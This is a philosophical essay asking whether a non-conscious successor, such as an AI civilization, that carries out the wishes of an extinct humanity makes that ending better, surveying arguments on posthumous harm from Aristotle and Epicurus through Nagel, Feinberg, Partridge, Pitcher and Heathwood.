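# Whether a non-conscious successor that fulfils the wishes of an extinct humanity adds value

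## The two endings being compared and the terms needed

People want things to happen after they die. They write wills, ask for cremation rather than burial, and start work that they know others will have to finish. Philosophers disagree about whether granting such wishes does the dead any good. The question goes back at least to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) quotes him reporting a popular belief that honour, dishonour and the fortunes of one's children can be good or bad for a dead man, just as they can for a living man who never hears of them. The usual cases involve one dead person and many living people, who benefit when the wishes are granted because they enjoy the finished work and take comfort in the thought that their own wills will count. Considering a case with no one left alive helps to show whether fulfilling the wishes of the dead matters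 apart from these benefits.

In both endings, humanity dies out. In the *plain ending*, no agent of any kind acts in the world again. In the other, the same people live the same lives and die at the same moment from the same cause, but a civilization they built outlasts them. This civilization, the *faithful successor*, is non-conscious, which means that it has no experiences. It scatters ashes where people asked, tends graves, finishes a half-built cathedral and completes the dictionary of a dying language. The question is whether the ending with the faithful successor is any less bad than the plain one.

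Advanced artificial intelligence is the most likely candidate for this role, and a few philosophers have begun to debate whether machine successors would be worth creating. But the question would be the same for any agents, machines or not, that could act and plan without feeling anything.

### What stays the same

The two endings must be identical except for what happens afterwards. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built his cases this way in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977). He imagined a man who devotes thirty years to an institution and dies contented. In one version, the institution collapses a month before his death and his friends hide the news. In the other, it begins to fail a month after his death. He learns nothing of this in either version, so if only one is a misfortune for him, the reason must be the timing of his death.

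The human lives are identical in both endings, including what people think and what they expect to follow them. If people in one ending died happier because they knew a faithful successor was coming, anyone could count their extra comfort as a gain without holding any view about the dead.

Nobody survives, even in an altered form. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating* (2024) raises the strange possibility that a non-conscious machine with the right chain of memories and beliefs might be the continuation of a particular human being, but the faithful successor is not a continuation of anyone. The comparison also assumes no afterlife. Heathwood makes the same assumption in *Posthumous Harm* (2025), because souls who watched events on earth could gain or suffer from them in the ordinary way. He also assumes that people stop existing when they die and do not continue to exist as corpses.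 This makes the puzzle sharper, because there is then no one for a later event to happen to.

The comparison also assumes that there are no conscious beings left for the successor to affect. No conscious visitors ever arrive to admire the cathedral, and no animals with experiences remain, because treating them well or badly would affect the comparison. Real extinctions would rarely meet these conditions, but the conditions ensure that if the faithful successor makes the ending better, it does not do so by making anyone feel better.

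The harm of the deaths is also the same in both endings. On the leading account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a death is bad for someone if her life as a whole goes worse for her than it would have gone had she not died then. The entry's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had thirty more years, most of them good. Her death harms her greatly, but the harm is the same in both endings because she dies at 25 in each. Heathwood points out that a person can consistently believe that death harms people and that nothing after death does. The generations who will never be born are also missing from both endings, so the comparison doesn't settle how bad extinction is.

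### The indifferent successor as a control

The ending with the faithful successor differs from the plain ending in two ways. Human wishes come true, and a large, intricate, active civilization exists where there would otherwise be none. Someone might prefer the successor ending only because she thinks order and ingenuity are better than rubble, and not because it fulfils human wishes.

A third case separates the two. The *indifferent successor* is also non-conscious, and it is as large, as clever and as long-lived as the faithful one. It succeeds at its own aims just as often. But its aims have nothing to do with what people wanted: perhaps it arranges asteroids by mass, forever. Let F, I and P stand for the value of the outcomes with the faithful successor, the indifferent successor and the plain ending. Then

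F − P = (F − I) + (I − P).

F − I is what fidelity to human wishes contributes, and I − P is what the mere presence of a non-conscious civilization contributes. Someone can think that F is better than P and still think that fidelity is worth nothing, if she attributes the whole difference to the civilization's presence.

The indifferent successor is a cleaner control if it works far from anything people cared about, so that it neither helps nor hinders their wishes. Some wishes come true by default in the plain ending. For example, a man who wanted his grave left alone gets his wish if nobody is there to dig. An indifferent successor that quarried the cemetery would defeat that wish, and F − I would then mix the good of fulfilling wishes with the bad of defeating them.

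### Well-being and impersonal value

"Better" here can mean better for someone or impersonally better. A person's well-being is how good her life is for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. The entry also describes a world that contains only a Vermeer. If that world is better than an empty one, the painting has impersonal value, meaning it makes the world better without being good for anyone. The cathedral that the faithful successor finishes is much like that Vermeer, since nobody will ever see it.

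G. E. Moore rejected the distinction. He argued that "good for me" adds nothing to "good": when someone calls pleasure good for her, she can only mean that the pleasure is good or that her having it is good. If Moore was right, it makes no sense to ask whether the faithful successor benefits the dead as opposed to improving the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore's argument assumes what it was meant to prove, that "good" is the only notion anyone needs. Welfarism takes the opposite extreme and holds that well-being is the only value. A welfarist has to say that the lonely Vermeer is worth nothing, and that a faithful successor improves matters only if it is good for someone.

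A posthumous benefit is an improvement in how well a person's life went that depends on events after her death. Some philosophers suspect that the word "harm" requires a living victim. Heathwood, following Fred Feldman, notes that this matters little, because an event might still be *bad for* a dead person even if "harm" were the wrong word for it.

Whether people can benefit from events after their deaths depends partly on what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and his division is now standard.

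Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse. On this view, a party with friends is good for a woman because she enjoys it, and it is no worse for her if the friends privately despise her, as long as she never finds out or suffers for it. Since the dead have no experiences, hedonism implies that nothing that happens after people die can benefit or harm them.

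Desire satisfactionism is the view that a life goes better when the person's desires come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who wants her child to be happy. The child is happy, but has moved so far away that the two will never be in touch again. On the simplest form of the theory, the child's happiness is good for the parent, although she will never know about it. Most desire theorists add that a stronger desire counts for more. The theory extends easily past death. If a man wants to be cremated and his relatives bury him, he has not got what he wanted. Some versions are narrower, such as the one Parfit named the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

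According to the objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's suggestions include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. On this view, a bored pupil who comes to understand why the tides rise is better off, even if she had no wish to learn it. Events after a person's death can also affect how well their life went, depending on what is on the list. Heathwood imagines that the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the next year. If false belief is bad for people and Tarantino loses, Walken's life had one more bad thing in it. The same reasoning would apply to a mason who died believing that the cathedral would one day be finished. His belief is true if the faithful successor follows him and false if nothing does.

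Heathwood doubts that we can first settle which theory of well-being is correct and then use it to decide whether the dead can benefit, and he seems right. Some desire theorists find posthumous benefit so hard to believe that they have restricted their theory to exclude it, so the verdict about the dead is already part of the evidence for or against the theory. Someone can also accept posthumous benefit without accepting desire satisfactionism in full, since an objective list theory that includes desire fulfilment would be enough.

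### Fulfilment without a feeling of satisfaction

The word "satisfaction" is misleading here, and the name "desire satisfactionism" adds to the confusion. Feinberg, borrowing from the philosopher W. D. Ross, distinguishes the *fulfilment* of a want from its *satisfaction*. A want is fulfilled when what the person wanted comes into existence. Satisfaction is the pleasant feeling she normally has when she believes this has happened. Either can occur without the other. A writer may finish the book she has worked on for years and feel only tired, while a father who believes a false report that his son is safe may be as content as if it were true.

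Desire theorists usually mean fulfilment rather than satisfaction. Heathwood (2014) states in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on standard forms of the theory, a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, and that nobody has to feel anything. Once everyone is dead, nobody can feel satisfied, but a wish can still be fulfilled if what was wished for can still happen. The faithful successor fulfils wishes only in this sense.

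Feinberg thought that most people care more about the fulfilment of their wants than about the satisfaction that follows. In a footnote he credits Parfit with a qualification. If a person could learn that her wish had come true but would be disappointed by it, it is less clear that fulfilment is what matters. If she could never find out, Feinberg writes, everyone would agree that the important thing is for the wished-for event to happen. The people whose wishes the faithful successor carries out can never find out. But Feinberg's remark concerns only what the wisher cares about. A woman may care far more about the dictionary than about her feelings, and her life may still go no better for her when someone completes it.

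### The successor's own well-being

If fulfilled desires make a life go well, as desire satisfactionism holds, the successor might seem to have well-being of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for something close to this in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main examples are language agents, programs that wrap a language model in a system for storing memories and making plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. On many theories of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent meets this condition, so if desire satisfactionism is also true, a successful party is good for the agent whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have proved that such systems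 have well-being, and they concede that the argument would fail on a theory that ties desire to a disposition to feel pleasure.

They hold a minority position. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends the opposite view, that consciousness is what makes something a subject of well-being. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, says that few philosophers think consciousness is unnecessary for moral significance. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found respondents on both sides. Those who thought that welfare requires experience said little about other possible sources of welfare, such as goals and preferences.

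This dispute does not affect the comparison. If non-conscious agents have no well-being, there is none to count. If they do, the faithful and the indifferent successor have equal amounts, because they succeed equally often at what they aim to do, and the amounts cancel in F − I. The two therefore differ only in whether they fulfil the wishes of their human creators.

### How fidelity might matter

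The linguist in the dictionary example spends her life compiling it, and before she dies her colleagues promise to finish it. They then die along with everyone else, and the faithful successor writes the last entries.

Perhaps this benefits her, because the success of her life's main work made her life go better than she could have known. Hedonists must reject this view. Anyone who accepts it has to explain who receives the benefit, and when, given that she no longer exists.

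Another is that finishing the dictionary fulfils an obligation to her. Heathwood observes that there may be reason to respect a dead man's wish for cremation even if burial would not harm him, because burying him might violate his rights or break a promise. The philosopher Ernest Partridge held that the dead can be wronged but not harmed. Feinberg objected that if someone can be wronged after her death by a broken promise, it is hard to see why she cannot also be harmed. Sceptics can reverse the argument and conclude that because the dead cannot be harmed, they cannot be wronged either.

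Debts to the dead fit this comparison awkwardly. In the plain ending nobody is left to break a promise to the linguist, since her colleagues stop work on the dictionary only because they die. If breaking a promise is bad but keeping one adds no value, the ending with the faithful successor is no better in this respect than the plain ending. It is better only if keeping a promise to the dead is good in itself, and if a machine acting on the colleagues' instructions can count as the colleagues keeping it.

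Or completing the dictionary might have impersonal value, whether or not it benefits the linguist. The control challenges this suggestion most strongly, because an indifferent successor could produce something equally intricate that no human ever wanted. Fidelity adds value here only if finishing what people began has a value that a fresh start would lack. *AI Successors Worth Creating* also questions whether achievements have much value if no conscious being will ever notice them.

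Anyone who is both a hedonist and a welfarist must judge the two endings equally bad, because on those views together only experience counts, and the experiences are stipulated to be the same. The question remains open for anyone who rejects either view, and most of the argument since the 1970s has been about whether the dead can benefit.

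## Up to 1981: harms nobody feels, and Feinberg's surviving interests

In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus tells his reader to get used to the thought that death is nothing to us, and gives two reasons without separating them. The first is that good and evil require awareness, which death ends. The second is that while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. One can accept either reason and reject the other. A man in a deep coma, for example, exists but is aware of nothing. Epicurus wanted to cure the fear of death, but both reasons apply equally to whatever happens after it.

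A generation earlier, Aristotle had been less sure. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he discussed Solon's saying that we must see the end of a life before we call it happy. Aristotle held that happiness is an activity, so he found it absurd to call a man happy once he is dead. He had more trouble with the popular belief that honours and the fortunes of descendants affect the dead. If they did so without limit, a dead man would become happy and wretched by turns as his descendants prospered and failed. But Aristotle thought it unfriendly, and contrary to what people believe, to say that the fate of a man's children and friends makes no difference to his happiness. He concluded that if anything reaches the dead at all, its effect is too slight to change whether they are happy.

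His examples, descendants who prosper and fellow citizens who confer honours, require survivors, so they do not apply once humanity is extinct, whether or not a successor follows. But the belief he reported compares the dead man to a living man who never hears the news, and that comparison does not depend on survivors.

### The argument from unfelt harm

The main modern argument for posthumous harm starts from the same comparison. Heathwood calls it the argument from unfelt harm, and it has three steps:

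1. Some events are bad for a person even though they never affect her experience.
2. If so, it makes no relevant difference whether she is alive or dead when such an event occurs.
3. So some events that occur after a person's death are bad for her.

The same reasoning works for benefits. If it succeeds, finishing the linguist's dictionary could be good for the linguist.

Rejecting the first step means accepting the *experience requirement*, the claim that an event can be good or bad for a person only if her experience would have been different without it. The requirement has some appeal. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who asks how something could benefit a person if it never touches or alters her.

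Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, attacked the experience requirement in its everyday form, that what you don't know can't hurt you. He imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and whose acquaintances despise him but are polite to his face. The man never finds out and never suffers for it, so on the experience requirement none of this is a misfortune for him. Nagel thought this gets the explanation backwards. A man who discovers a betrayal is unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to see why the discovery should hurt. Feinberg made a parallel point about benefits. People feel satisfied because they think they have got what they wanted, so they must have cared about getting it and not only about the feeling.

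Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined scientists who could give a person any experience she wanted. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, unaware that she is there, and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

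Many people judge that someone would be better off living the real life than having the same experiences in the tank, and Heathwood points out that this judgement conflicts with the experience requirement. Refusing to enter the tank doesn't by itself refute the requirement, since people can care about things that don't benefit them.

It is less clear how far the machine example applies to the dead. On Nozick's account, life in the tank lacks a person's own activity, character and contact with the world, and no later event can take these away from someone who had them. The linguist compiled most of a dictionary, whatever becomes of it. A case Nozick added in 1989 is closer to that of the dead. He asked whether we would want our children to have lives full of satisfactions that rested on deceptions they would never detect, such as friends who only pretend to admire their work, a partner with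 secret lovers, or children who detest them. Few people would want this. Nozick wrote that these deceived people want things to be as they seem, and take pleasure in them only because they believe that they are. The mason who dies happy, sure that others will finish the cathedral, is in a similar position if they abandon it, except that he was wrong about the future, while Nozick's victims are wrong about their lives as they live them.

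Feinberg offers the best case for the second step of the argument, that death makes no relevant difference. He imagined an enemy who spreads a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They despise him, but he never learns of it. Feinberg thought this plainly injured him, because he had an interest in a good reputation as well as in avoiding hurt feelings and lost income. He then imagined that the enemy waits until Feinberg is dead and forges documents that convince his widow, children and former colleagues that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. Feinberg asked why he would need to know about this second libel for it to harm him, if he did not need to know about the first.

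Feinberg noticed that the law seldom treats a dead man as having any interest defamation could injure. In the passage Heathwood quotes, he suggested that the reason was the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. Refuting the maxim for the living would also refute it for the dead, if there were no other obstacle.

### Running the argument backwards

A hedonist can use the same steps in reverse. She starts from the conviction that nothing can be bad for the dead and agrees that death makes no relevant difference. She concludes that events nobody feels are not bad for the living either, so Nagel's betrayed man has lost nothing. Heathwood reports that Ben Bramble argued for hedonism on this basis in 2016. James Stacey Taylor argued in the other direction in a 2012 book, defending hedonism and using it to reject posthumous harm. The denials of posthumous harm and of unfelt harm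 to the living had appeared together before. *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* attributes both to the classical utilitarian, who counts a frustrated desire as harm only if someone feels the frustration.

The argument is valid in either direction, so the choice depends on whether it is harder to give up the belief that the betrayed man is unfortunate or the belief that nothing can be bad for the dead. But the reversed argument also needs the claim that death makes no relevant difference, and many people who doubt posthumous harm have no reason to accept that claim. They may think the dead cannot be harmed because they do not exist, and still consistently think the betrayed man is unfortunate, since he does exist. Disbelief in posthumous harm is therefore weaker evidence for hedonism than it first appears.

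One relative of hedonism allows events after a person's death to matter. Heathwood describes a theory of Fred Feldman's on which only pleasures are good for people, but the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether what the person is pleased about is true. The mason took pleasure in the thought that the cathedral would one day be finished. On a theory like Feldman's, that pleasure would be worth more if a faithful successor later finished the cathedral than if nobody did, although it felt the same either way. Only people who took pleasure in such expectations could gain this way, so someone who wanted the cathedral finished but had no hope of it would gain nothing.

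### The missing subject

Even if unfelt events can be bad for the living, the other half of Epicurus's argument still stands. Its modern form, the *existence requirement*, is that something can be bad in itself for a person at a time only if she exists at that time. The words "in itself" are needed because the cause of a harm can come before its victim exists. In Heathwood's example, a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules, but the harm comes when Jules exists to suffer it. If the plan for the linguist's dictionary collapses after her death, she does not exist then or later to suffer anything.

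Harm and benefit seem to need someone to receive them, and an event after a person's death seems to come too late to affect her life. *The vulnerability of the dead* (Scarre 2013) states this problem of the missing subject forcefully, although Heathwood counts Scarre among the defenders of posthumous harm. A mother may have wanted to raise virtuous citizens, but if her children become layabouts or bank robbers after she dies, there is nobody left for this to be bad for.

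Nagel's essay contains one way to resist this. He described an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, happy as long as he has a full stomach and a dry nappy. The patient doesn't mind his condition, and nobody pities an ordinary baby for being in it. We pity the intelligent adult, who has disappeared. Nagel concluded that a person's good and bad fortune depends on his history and possibilities as well as his state at each moment. The example shows that someone can have a misfortune that isn't visible in his present condition, but it doesn't refute the existence requirement, because the patient still exists.

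Nagel went on to argue that some goods and evils are relations between a person and circumstances that may lie outside his life in space or time. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise could injure the dead man directly. Nagel still thought that every loss needs someone who suffers it and who existed at some time, but he denied that the loss itself must have a date. His view treats the dead differently from people who never live. Beethoven's childlessness, for example, is no misfortune for the children he might have had. Applied to an extinct humanity, this would mean that a successor could benefit everyone who ever lived but not the generations that extinction prevented.

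However, misfortunes without dates are hard to accept. A headache is bad for someone while it hurts, and Heathwood adds that ridicule behind a living man's back seems bad for him when it happens. Heathwood finds it suspiciously convenient to say that only posthumous misfortunes lack a date.

### Feinberg's surviving interests

Feinberg gave his first answer in a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and unborn generations, which Heathwood thinks may contain the first extended discussion of posthumous harm in Western philosophy. Feinberg conceded that a corpse has no interests, but said we can think of some of the interests a man had while alive as surviving him. He added that if this is a kind of fiction, most living people have a real interest in keeping it up.

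By 1977 Feinberg had a theory to support the idea. A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, and to harm her is to invade one of her interests. In Feinberg's example, Cain punches Abel on the nose. The punch directly harms Abel's interest in having an undamaged nose, and harms Abel himself only derivatively, because the interest is his. An interest is harmed when what the person wanted fails to come about, whatever anyone feels. If events directly harm interests, and harm people only derivatively, an event could harm an interest after its owner's death. Feinberg compared this to creditors charging a dead man's debts to his estate.

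Feinberg also needed the theory to explain the harm of death. He imagined a man in his prime, with many projects and nobody close enough to mourn him. An unseen gunman shoots the man in the back of the head. He is in a harmed condition for at most a fraction of a second, because after that he no longer exists. Yet the killer has defeated almost everything the man was living for. If harm is done to a person's interests, the killing can harm him even though he stops existing almost at once.

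On Feinberg's account, only some interests can survive a person's death. These include interests in a good reputation, in the triumph of a cause and in the welfare of loved ones. Interests in personal achievement, enjoyment and self-respect end with the person, and later events can neither promote nor defeat them. Feinberg also observed that people often want to be the ones who bring something about. His own interest in producing an excellent book would not be fully satisfied if someone else produced it.

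This limits what even a perfectly faithful successor could do. If the linguist wanted to complete the dictionary herself, her death defeated that wish. The successor can serve only her interest in there being a complete dictionary. The extinction itself defeats the interest that parents had in their children living long and happy lives. The interests that remain are mostly people's concerns for works, places and causes.

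The theory replaces the missing subject with an interest, which is the wrong sort of thing. The question was whether the linguist is better off, and a benefit to a free-standing interest answers it only if the interest is still hers in a way that makes what is good or bad for it good or bad for her. Feinberg himself abandoned the idea in 1984 because it seemed to turn each interest into a little person. Others have since proposed different stand-ins. Daniel Sperling suggested a "Human Subject" that always exists, though not materially, and Christopher Frugé suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood asks how a person could turn into such a thing, and how something without consciousness could fare well or badly at all.

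### Partridge's objection

Ernest Partridge argued against surviving interests in 1981, while Feinberg still accepted them. He granted Feinberg's distinction between fulfilment and satisfaction. But he argued that a want must belong to someone, and after a person dies nobody is left to have it. He concluded that death removes the point of fulfilment as well as the possibility of satisfaction.

Partridge accepted that some relations outlast a person. Solomon Guggenheim, for example, is still the benefactor of everyone who enjoys the museum he founded. But Partridge argued that the dead cannot have interests, because on Feinberg's own definition whoever has an interest stands to gain or lose, and nothing that happens now can change any moment of a completed life. Future people don't exist now either, but he held that they can have an interest in clean air, because what we do can still change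 how their lives go.

Partridge saw that this argument covered more than the dead. If a libel never affects a living man, it doesn't alter a moment of his life either. Partridge could find no logical difference between this man and the dead one, and he reluctantly concluded that the libel harms neither. He then tried to explain why it seems to. Readers of Feinberg's story find it hard to believe that the libel will never affect the victim, perhaps through unexplained coldness or a lost job. They also know about the libel, and they attribute their own judgement of it to a victim who has no view of it.

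This may partly explain why the man in the libel case seems to be harmed. But it would justify dismissing that intuition only if there were independent reason to think that no harm occurred. Partridge's reason is that the libel changes no moment of the man's life. This assumes that a life's value depends only on what it contains moment by moment, which Nagel had denied. Partridge seems right that interests cannot exist without their owners, but it doesn't follow that later events cannot matter to how well the owner's life went.

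### Respecting the dead for the sake of the living

Partridge thought people were not free to disregard a dead person's wishes. His main example was Alfred Nobel. If Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages, nothing in Nobel's life would have been different. But Nobel endowed the prizes because he could expect later generations to honour his will, as his own generation honoured earlier wills. If heirs routinely set wills aside, people would soon learn of it, stop making such provisions, and lose the satisfaction of planning for things they cared about beyond their own lifetimes. Each generation therefore protects its own plans by carrying out those of the generation before.

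Partridge conceded that someone keeping a promise to her dead father rarely reasons like this. She thinks she owes it to him. Partridge did not see this as an objection, because he was asking why a society should want its members to have such motives, not describing the motives themselves. He answered that everyone in the society lives better when its members have them.

This explanation may work in ordinary life, but it fails once nobody is left alive. When the faithful successor scatters ashes and tends graves, no one remains to make a will or worry about whether others will honour it. People may have benefited from being able to make plans knowing that the successor would carry them out, but that benefit came from their confidence while they were alive, which is the same in both endings. If the needs of the living are the only reason to respect the wishes of the dead, the faithful successor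 is no better in this respect than the plain ending, or than a successor that spends its time sorting asteroids.

A smaller case casts doubt on Partridge's explanation. The last person alive has promised her dying brother that she will bury him beside their parents. After he dies, she is tired, the ground is hard and nobody will ever know whether she does it. Most of us would probably think that she still has some reason to dig. Her reason cannot be that digging protects the practice of keeping promises, because the practice ends with her. Perhaps the promise binds her whether or not keeping it is useful, or perhaps the burial is good for her brother. Partridge could say instead that she is following a habit of mind that was useful while there were other people but no longer has a purpose. That answer is consistent, but it is hard to believe when we imagine her situation.

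Partridge's paper also leaves open the possibility that something can be good without being good for anyone. He wrote that, from a detached point of view, being well thought of is good in itself, whether or not it is good for the person concerned. He used the remark to explain why people mistakenly think the dead have interests, and did not develop it. But if fulfilled wishes were good in the same way, the faithful successor could make the ending better even if Partridge was right that nothing can benefit the dead.

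## From 1984: Feinberg and Pitcher on the living person as the one harmed

Partridge had objected that interests need an owner, and that after a death nobody is left to own them. In 1984 George Pitcher proposed in a short essay, *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, that the owner is the person as she was when alive. Feinberg adopted the proposal in his book *Harm to Others* the same year. They held that when something that happens after a woman's death is bad for her, it makes her worse off during her life. Heathwood calls this *antemortem view* the standard way of dealing with the missing subject. Kant had expressed a similar idea in 1797, when he wrote that someone who falsely repeats something evil about him a hundred years later injures him "right now".

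### Pitcher's argument

Pitcher's argument rests on a distinction that Franchitti explains in *I Owe It to Her*. We can describe dead people as they were when alive or as they are now. A woman who says that her grandmother cheated at cards is describing the antemortem person, but if she says that her grandmother is ashes in an urn, she is describing the postmortem person. Pitcher thought that nobody could wrong a postmortem person, whom he described as "just so much dust" (quoted in Plauché 2005, *Life, Death, and Harm*).

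Pitcher began with wrongs because fewer people doubt that we can wrong the dead than that we can harm them. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, summarises the argument before arguing against it. You break your promise to a friend if you agree to do something after his death and then don't do it, and you slander him if you falsely accuse him of a crime once he is dead. Pitcher held that the victim in both cases is the friend as he was when alive, since he is the person you made the promise to and whose reputation you damaged.

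Pitcher then extended this to harm. He defined a misfortune for someone as an event contrary to one or more of that person's important desires or interests. People have important desires about what happens after they die, so events after their death can be misfortunes for them.

Ott (2012), in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, complains that this definition makes it impossible to grade students fairly, or to break up with anybody, without harming people. That is a fair complaint about the word "harm", but a student who badly wanted to pass and failed is worse off in one respect, even if her teacher did nothing wrong. The question about the dead requires only that someone be worse off in this way.

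Pitcher thought posthumous harm seems impossible because people assume that a harm must change its victim's state and that the victim must be aware of it. Ott illustrates Pitcher's answer with a father whose daughter dies in India, thousands of miles away. Her death is a terrible misfortune for him because of what he cares about, even though he has not heard the news. It would be absurd to suppose that her death instantly changed his body or mind. Similarly, a wife becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, wherever she is.

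Pitcher's main example involves distance in time rather than space. Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at 14. Suppose that William had a genetic condition that made his early death inevitable. Berkeley loved him and wanted him to live, so having a son who was going to die young was a misfortune for Berkeley, and would have been even if he had not known about the condition. Now suppose that Berkeley had died first and never learned that William died young. Pitcher held that Berkeley would still have suffered that misfortune while alive. He wrote that the shadow of harm "can reach back across the chasm even of a person's death".

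### Feinberg's change of mind

Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of "Preposthumous" Harm*, points out that Feinberg had read Pitcher's essay before it appeared. The essay gave him a better candidate for the victim of posthumous harm than surviving interests, which he had come to think bizarre. On the new account, the person who had the interests is the one harmed, but the interests still matter because their success or failure determines how well off that person was.

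Feinberg also imagined a man called Smith whose cause fails after his death. He held that the harm to Smith begins when Smith has invested enough in the cause to make it one of his interests. From then on, Smith is "playing a losing game". The later failure makes nothing new true of him, but it lets people discover that he was losing. The linguist in the plain ending would be in Smith's position. From the time she took the dictionary to heart, she was working on something that nobody would ever finish, although she worked just as happily as she would have if a successor were going to finish it.

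Pitcher and Feinberg hold that the harmful event comes after a person's death but the harm comes before it, so Waluchow called the harm "preposthumous". Many critics object that there can be no harm without an existing victim. Scarre replies in *The vulnerability of the dead* that Pitcher and Feinberg agree with this.

### The last cigarette

Pitcher thought backward causation was absurd and denied that he needed it, though his view may seem to require it when the event comes later than the harm. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president of the United States, he said that if someone blew up the world during the next presidency, that would make it true that Reagan was already the penultimate president, even though the explosion would not have done anything to Reagan.

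Heathwood makes the same point with a smoker called Mia. She finishes a cigarette and says it is the last she will smoke. Five years later she lights another, so the earlier cigarette was not her last. Lighting the new one does not change how the old one tasted or how long it burned. It only makes the description "Mia's last cigarette" false, which is possible because that description is partly about the future.

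Desires about the future behave in the same way. Suppose that Zed wants his relatives to cremate him.

1. After Zed's death, his relatives bury him.
2. So the desire that Zed had while alive was a frustrated one, just as Mia's cigarette was not her last.
3. Having a frustrated desire is bad for a person at the time he has it.
4. So Zed was worse off while he was alive and wanted cremation.

Taylor, the hedonist critic of posthumous harm, accepted in his 2012 book that later events can innocently make earlier descriptions true. But he argued that defenders of the antemortem view still had to show that this is innocent when the description is of a harm. Heathwood answers with the reasoning above, in which the second step is no more mysterious than the case of Mia's cigarette and the last step only applies the third.

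This seems to answer the charge of backward causation, but it gives less support to the third step. A sceptic can say that Zed's frustrated desire makes no difference to how good his life was, just as Mia's cigarette was no better or worse for not being her last. To answer the sceptic, defenders need cases of unfelt harm, such as Nagel's betrayed man, and the cigarette example adds nothing to those.

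Some critics object that the view requires a fixed future. In Hauskeller's update of Pitcher's example, Barack Obama would have been the penultimate American president if Donald Trump had turned out to be the last. But Hauskeller denies that this could have been true in advance, because then no other president could have followed Trump. Ott also thinks that the view requires determinism, but he doesn't object to it for that reason. Both seem to confuse what will happen with what must happen. If it is true today that Mia will smoke again, then she will, but she may still have a choice. If she were going to resist, it would be true today that she won't smoke again.

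A defender can concede that statements about an undecided future are not yet true or false. Zed's desire would then become frustrated only when his relatives bury him. Heathwood allows that this position may have serious problems, but says that backward causation is not one of them. An open future makes little difference to the comparison between the plain ending and the faithful successor, because each ending is a complete history with nothing left undecided.

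### The dilemma

Heathwood combines the missing subject and backward causation into a single argument against posthumous harm:

1. If events after a person's death can harm her, they make her worse off either after she dies or before.
2. They cannot make her worse off after she dies, because she does not exist then.
3. They cannot make her worse off before she dies, because that would require a later event to cause an earlier harm.
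4. So events after a person's death cannot harm her.

The last-cigarette case removes the reason given in the third step, but there are other reasons to doubt that the harm could occur during the person's life.

Joan Callahan raised one objection in 1987. Suppose that Zed's relatives order a cremation, but a negligent mortician buries him. If the burial harmed Zed while he was alive, Callahan argued, the mortician would have been to blame for the harm then, long before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that a defender of the view can hold that the mortician is to blame only after acting, even if the harm came earlier. This seems right, since we blame people for what they do, and the mortician had not yet done anything wrong while Zed was alive.

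Christopher Belshaw's objection is harder to answer. He held that to call someone harmed is to say that his internal condition is worse than it was, or than it would otherwise have been. Suppose you spend years on a book that fails completely after your death, when it might have done very well. Belshaw remarked that "either way, your experience is the same". Walter Glannon similarly held that harm requires a change for the worse in the properties of a person's body or mind. Nothing that happens after Zed's death can cause such a change in the living Zed.

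Scarre replies that Belshaw has assumed a subjective account of well-being, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. This is fair, though Glannon's version is less narrow than the experience requirement. On his version, an unnoticed fatal disease can be a harm because it damages the body before the patient feels anything. But the betrayal of Nagel's man cannot be a harm, because his body and mind are just as they would have been if his friends were loyal. Anyone who thinks his friends' contempt is bad for him already believes that a person can be worse off because of something outside their body and mind.

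Scarre also tests the view against a case Aristotle used. Priam, king of Troy, saw the Greeks destroy his family and his city. Suppose he had died a little earlier, while the Greek fleet was still at sea and nobody in Troy suspected anything. He would have escaped the grief, but Scarre finds it hard to believe that all would have been well with him, since everything he had built was about to fall. In one respect an earlier death would have been worse, because he would have died deluded.

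The faithful successor, however, would bring about successes, and Scarre admits that these can look different. He imagines a painter, Vin Gough, who craves the approval of critics, rarely sells a picture, and dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed. Years later the critics decide that his paintings are masterpieces. It sounds strained to say that this raised the living painter's well-being.

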